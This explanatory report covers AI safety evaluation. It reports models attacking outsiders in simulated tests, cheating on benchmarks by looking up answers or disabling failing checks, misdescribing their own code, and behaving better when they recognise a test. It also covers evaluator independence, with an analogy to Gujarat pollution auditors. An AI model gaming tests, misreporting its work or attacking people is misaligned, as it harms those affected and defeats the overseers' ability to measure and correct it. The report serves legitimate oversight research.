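Both models scored zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's attitudes might have attacked, so GPT-5.5's perfect score partly reflects its limited capability.

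Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently credit the fall in attacks to better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the fall, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

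A rough calculation shows how much recognition would have to explain. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises an alignment test and otherwise attacks at a fixed rate $r$. If it recognises a share $a$ of the tests, evaluators observe an attack rate of

$$(1-a)\,r.$$

For Mythos 5, with $a = 0.02$ and an observed rate of 60%, $r$ is about 61%. If Mythos 5.1 had the same $r$, it would have to recognise 99.5% of the tests to reach its published rate of 0.3%. Recognition that good seems unlikely, so Anthropic's training probably did make the model less inclined to attack. But if Mythos 5.1 recognised 90% of the tests, it would have attacked in 3% of the rest, which is ten times the published rate but a twentieth of Mythos 5's $r$. The calculation assumes that recognition is equally likely in every scenario. If the most tempting scenarios are also the most obvious tests, recognition could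 explain more of the drop.

Astra may have recognised a simulation rather than an alignment test. In 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results from its tools were fabricated. A model that believes nothing is real may attack because it thinks nobody can be hurt, so Astra's 32% attack rate could be too high. Suspecting an alignment test can instead make an attack rate too low. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model calls its surroundings simulated. Mythos 5, for example, had referred to the real people it attacked in July as "personas".

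OpenAI calls Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, but UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked outsiders more often than Sol. These findings could both be right if Astra behaves better across most work but worse in long hacking exercises, where it also has more skill to misuse. Its belief that the tools were fake may also explain some of the difference. Still, a test that OpenAI hadn't designed found a problem that readers would not have expected from OpenAI's overall conclusion.

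### Models that look up the answers

Models can also raise their scores by cheating on the tasks. In 2025, CAISI, the AI testing centre at the American standards agency NIST, searched its old evaluation logs for cheating, using a language model to flag suspicious runs and people to check the successful ones. It found two kinds. In "solution contamination", a model gets an answer it wasn't supposed to have access to. In "grader gaming", it passes the automatic grader's checks without doing the task.

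Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions, many of which have solutions online. GPT-5 passed three times by finding an answer on the internet, and o3 did so once. On 498 problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a later version of the software that already contained the fix. o4-mini passed five problems with changes that satisfied the tests but would not have worked as real repairs, for example by disabling the check that revealed the fault. In a third benchmark, where models had to exploit a particular security flaw, several produced the required effect by other means, such as GPT-4o, which overwhelmed the server with random data.

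These numbers are small: five problems out of 498 would change a score by only one percentage point. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model that CAISI checked for guessing on Cybench tried to guess at least one answer, and none succeeded. CAISI's search may also have missed some cheating. Other evaluators found larger effects. NIST mentions that models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked their access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks. In another study, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly, and some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. More capable models generally cheated more.

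NIST counts an unintended solution as cheating even if the model broke no stated rule, because the score no longer measures what the evaluator intended. Cheating also makes comparisons unfair to models that solve the task as intended. A developer may benefit from cheating without planning to, since reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader accepts, including shortcuts.

The newest results suggest that this has become rarer, at least in some companies' models. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in every model it had checked on its hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. OpenAI's models showed no clear improvement at that stage. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

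In December Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI agents cheat, based on 25 scenarios. In one, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. According to InternetUA, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

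Gray Swan's figures compare models at one moment, and its scenarios differ from AISI's, so the two sets of results don't establish a fall from 12.6% to 0.8%. Running an older and a newer model on the same test gives better evidence of a trend. The LessWrong writer peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a honeypot task with and without an opening line in the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

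| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Without the added line, the cheating rate fell from 57% for Fable 5.2's predecessor to 34% for Fable 5.2, which suggests some real improvement. With the line, it fell from 53% to 7%, because the line hardly affected the older model but removed about four fifths of the newer one's cheating. An evaluator whose test looked like a test would therefore have overestimated the improvement. The unlabelled version may also have looked suspicious to Fable 5.2, in which case 34% is still too low.

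peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single task chosen because the effect there seemed likely to be large. On a wider set of traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, far above the 4.1% that Gray Swan measured for both. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was also easy to miss, because the model had misdescribed what its own code did. On a separate coding task with a flawed grader, which nobody had designed as a trap, it exploited the flaw. Developers seem to have reduced cheating most in situations that are recognisably traps. How much they have reduced it in ordinary work is less certain.

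### Repair and gaming

A developer can reply that training against a failure is how it fixes the failure. If testers find that a model will help with a fraud when the request is written as a poem, the developer has to train it on something like that poem, and it would be absurd to leave the fault in place just to keep the test separate from training. Developers have a particular reason to train against cheating. InternetUA reports that Anthropic research in August 2026 showed that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to behave badly in more serious ways.

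The reply is right about the training but doesn't settle what the new score means. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks on new models to check that they no longer work. A pass shows that a known fault is gone, which benefits users even if the model has learned nothing more general. But it reveals little about faults that nobody has found yet, and a regulator needs to know about those when deciding whether to trust the model.

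Repair and gaming produce different patterns of results. In a hypothetical case, a model misbehaved 20% of the time before its developer trained against the problem, and the training reduced the rate on the original test to 1%.

| Where evaluators measure misbehaviour | If training repaired the fault | If the model learned the test | If the model learned to recognise tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 1% | 1% | 1% |
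| New tests it can recognise | 3% | 18% | 2% |
| Ordinary use | 3% | 18% | 18% |

New tests expose a model that has learned only the original test. They don't distinguish a model whose behaviour has been fixed from one that behaves well only when it recognises a test, and the second model may even score slightly better. To tell these two apart, evaluators need results from real use, or from tests that the model mistakes for real use.

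OpenAI came close to measuring ordinary use when it ran Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks drawn from real work should be harder to recognise as tests than invented scenarios, and Longterm Wiki reports that models showed much less awareness of being tested in OpenAI's evaluations based on real traffic. But Astra reveals less in its chain of thought, so if the flags depended partly on that text, some of the drop may reflect misbehaviour that was harder to see. OpenAI also monitors Astra for misalignment when customers use it with tools, which could eventually show how it behaves in ordinary use.

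Evaluators can account for test recognition by changing the prompt or suppressing the relevant features inside the model, then comparing its behaviour when it believes it is being tested with its behaviour when it doesn't. They can also make tests more realistic. One automatic filter for unrealistic scenarios reduced awareness by 47.3%, according to Longterm Wiki. A developer shouldn't simply train a model to stop mentioning tests, because the model might still recognise them as well as before, and evaluators would lose one of the few signs of recognition they have.

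In all these cases, the developers did the training themselves. Agencies sell training that prepares chatbots for the Chinese content test, but there is no documented case outside China of a vendor selling training aimed at a particular safety test. This is only weak evidence that nobody sells it, because developers rarely publish their training-data contracts. Gray Swan builds automated attacks for testing models, and Kili sells evaluations written by experts. A developer could use either product to find and repair faults or to rehearse for a similar test, and the vendor might not know which.

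## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A tester who depends on a company for work has a reason to let that company pass. European carmakers chose and paid the technical services that tested their cars, and OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark before using it to advertise a model. Neither case shows how much the payment mattered, because nobody knows what a tester without such ties would have reported. Researchers ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that compared testers with and without such ties.

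### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, Gujarat required factories likely to pollute heavily to send the state regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor. Auditors visited three times a year and measured pollutants in waste water and chimney gases. They could lose their certification for a false report and could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row. But each factory hired and paid its own auditor, so a reputation for leniency brought in clients. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors probably made up some of their readings.

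The experiment covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee averaging 45,000 rupees, enough for a real audit and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
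- In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, and had put 73% of them at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance, compared with about 5% under the new system.

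Factories under the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues say this is because the regulator saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit. A few extreme polluters in the comparison group also account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

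Because the researchers introduced the new system as a package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. But several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the factories under the new one, so the new system didn't work merely by attracting more honest firms. The firms' extra income can't explain the change either, because they would have had that money for their other audits too.

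The evidence on paying auditors for accuracy is weaker. When this pay began, reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with the old system, but the researchers hadn't randomised the timing, so another change may explain the rise. The parts of the new system probably also depend on one another. Factories free to choose their auditors would still pick lenient ones even if the fee were fixed, and a randomly assigned auditor could keep the fee and invent the numbers if nobody repeated the readings.

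*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a companion experiment in Gujarat by the same four economists. They doubled the rate of government inspections at some factories, but compliance rose only slightly, partly because the extra inspections were assigned at random and found fewer extreme polluters than the ones the regulator chose. More testing is therefore not enough if it doesn't reach the worst cases. Even an honest auditor in Gujarat could miss some of the worst polluters, because factories knew the date of each audit and could run their filters that day.

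### Who evaluates the leading AI models

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested an AI model shortly before its release. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI arranged outside tests of deception, hacking and the ability to work alone for long periods, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as employees.

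Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. METR publishes its own risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can't block a report but can require redactions in categories agreed in advance. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture among these categories.

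A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project on whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

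| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluators | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Payment to METR | None | None |
| Staff and duration | Six people | Six from Apollo for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | A separate agreed scope for each assessor |
| Developer's control over reports | Redactions in set categories, no veto | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay |
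| Evaluators' right to comment | METR may say whether it thinks a redaction is justified | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

OpenAI's terms give evaluators less access than it promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had offered. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same criticism in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but considers all four assessors good choices.

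Anthropic and OpenAI pushed for significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to bar evaluators from working inside more than one company at a time. This would protect secrets, but an evaluator with only one client has more to lose by offending it.

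METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

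METR still disagreed with its host in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have had little reason to publish this. However, the redactions make it harder for readers to judge who is right.

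### Money and other kinds of dependence

METR accepts free model access from developers but no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It can afford this because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Few organisations could raise as much, and Anthropic's other large evaluator works on commercial terms.

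That evaluator is Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps businesses use AI. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A pooled fund would resemble the one in Gujarat, especially if someone other than the developers assigned the evaluators. If each developer chose its own evaluator, evaluators would still have the same reason to be lenient.

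An evaluator can also depend on a developer without taking its money. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

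Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic published its terms. Those terms give the company no veto, which answers part of the criticism but not the point about authority. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. The law likewise required Gujarat's factories to submit to an audit. METR has no such legal backing, so it has to consider whether it will lose access to the next model if its report is harsh.

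Taxpayers fund the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, so neither needs a developer's fees. AISI has published results a developer won't like, including the attacks by Mythos 5 and Astra. But both institutes rely largely on developers' cooperation to test a model before its release, because no general law in either country requires developers to give them access.

The European Union has gone further with a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act. For the most powerful general-purpose models, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators run tests in addition to their own. They can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they look for suitable evaluators and can't find any. They also promise not to store or analyse evaluators' test runs without permission, because a developer can collect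 secret questions from its own servers. The developer still picks the evaluator, but the Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model directly or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines.

### How much to tell the developer

A developer can use a detailed report on a model's failures to repair them, and also to choose what to train on before the next test. An evaluator who wants the model to become safer therefore has a good reason to coach the developer, even if nobody pays for the advice.

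In a hypothetical case, an evaluator writes 1,000 prompts, and a model misbehaves on 10% of them. The evaluator keeps a random half of the prompts secret and gives the developer the roughly 50 failures from the other half. The developer trains the model on those failures, and the evaluator runs all the prompts again.

| Prompts | Misbehaviour before training | Misbehaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
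| 500 disclosed to the developer | 10% | 1% |
| 500 kept secret | 10% | 6% |

The training partly fixed the fault, since the rate also fell on prompts the developer had never seen. The further fall from 6% to 1% occurred only on the disclosed prompts. The second test would have made the fault look almost gone if the evaluator had disclosed all 1,000 prompts. But disclosing none would have left the developer with much less information for fixing the fault, and the model might still misbehave 10% of the time.

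With this method, the developer gets half as many examples, and the secret half has to be large enough to give a reliable result (with 500 prompts and a rate of 6%, the standard error is about one percentage point). The method also does not catch a model that recognises both halves as tests.

An evaluator can reveal even less, such as only whether the model passed. Developers will find it hard to train on that result if the evaluator also limits the number of attempts. But withholding details is harder to justify when the fault is serious. If a model has explained how to make a nerve agent, the developer needs the whole conversation immediately, and the evaluator should then retire that prompt and write new ones for the next round. The new prompts should test for the same danger in different ways, because the developer may have fixed only one route to it.

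Evaluators who work inside a company can hardly limit the feedback they give it, because they talk to its staff every day. Transluce plans to give its findings to both OpenAI and the public. Apollo is assessing models from a company it worked with in 2025 on training against covert actions, so it may have to judge methods it helped to study, though it was open about the doubts over that training's results.

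Inside evaluators have an advantage that may outweigh this. They can check how a developer used the feedback, including whether it trained the model on material close to a test. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has simply taught a model to game an alignment benchmark. An evaluator who can read the training data, or compare the model before and after training, has a much better chance of finding out.

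Testing after release avoids some of these difficulties. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and an evaluator can use a commercial one through an ordinary account, so the developer can't choose the evaluator and may not know about the test. METR lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, three of which it produced without the developer's involvement, all on open-weight Chinese models. But an outsider with an ordinary account can't switch off a commercial model's filters and often can't read its full chain of thought. Testing after release also comes too late to prevent harm that a model does inside the company.

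### Whether independence costs access and expertise

Developers can object that the most independent evaluators would be among the least useful. Few people outside the leading companies know how to examine a model in training, and many of those who do have friends or former colleagues there. A developer is unlikely to show its secrets to someone it doesn't trust. If regulators excluded every evaluator with such ties, they might be left with people who could test only what any customer can use.

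Evaluators agree that they need access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also come from models that a company uses internally for months before release. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it offers the kind of evaluation it recommends, but the Hugging Face incident supports its argument.

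They answer the charge of dependence by being open about how they work. Apollo regards its right to explain the limits of its access as essential. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and recognise an evaluator who is too friendly with developers. An evaluator's social ties would then matter less, because readers would have less need to trust its judgement. But evaluators can be only as open as developers allow, and the redactions in METR's November report removed much of what readers would have needed to reach their own conclusions.

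Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, also emphasised expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If a test is repeatable, a second evaluator can rerun a random sample of the first one's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The second evaluator would need similar access but much less time. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be harder to copy. Two engineers measuring the smoke from the same chimney should get similar numbers, but evaluators have no settled method for measuring whether an AI model would try to undermine human control.
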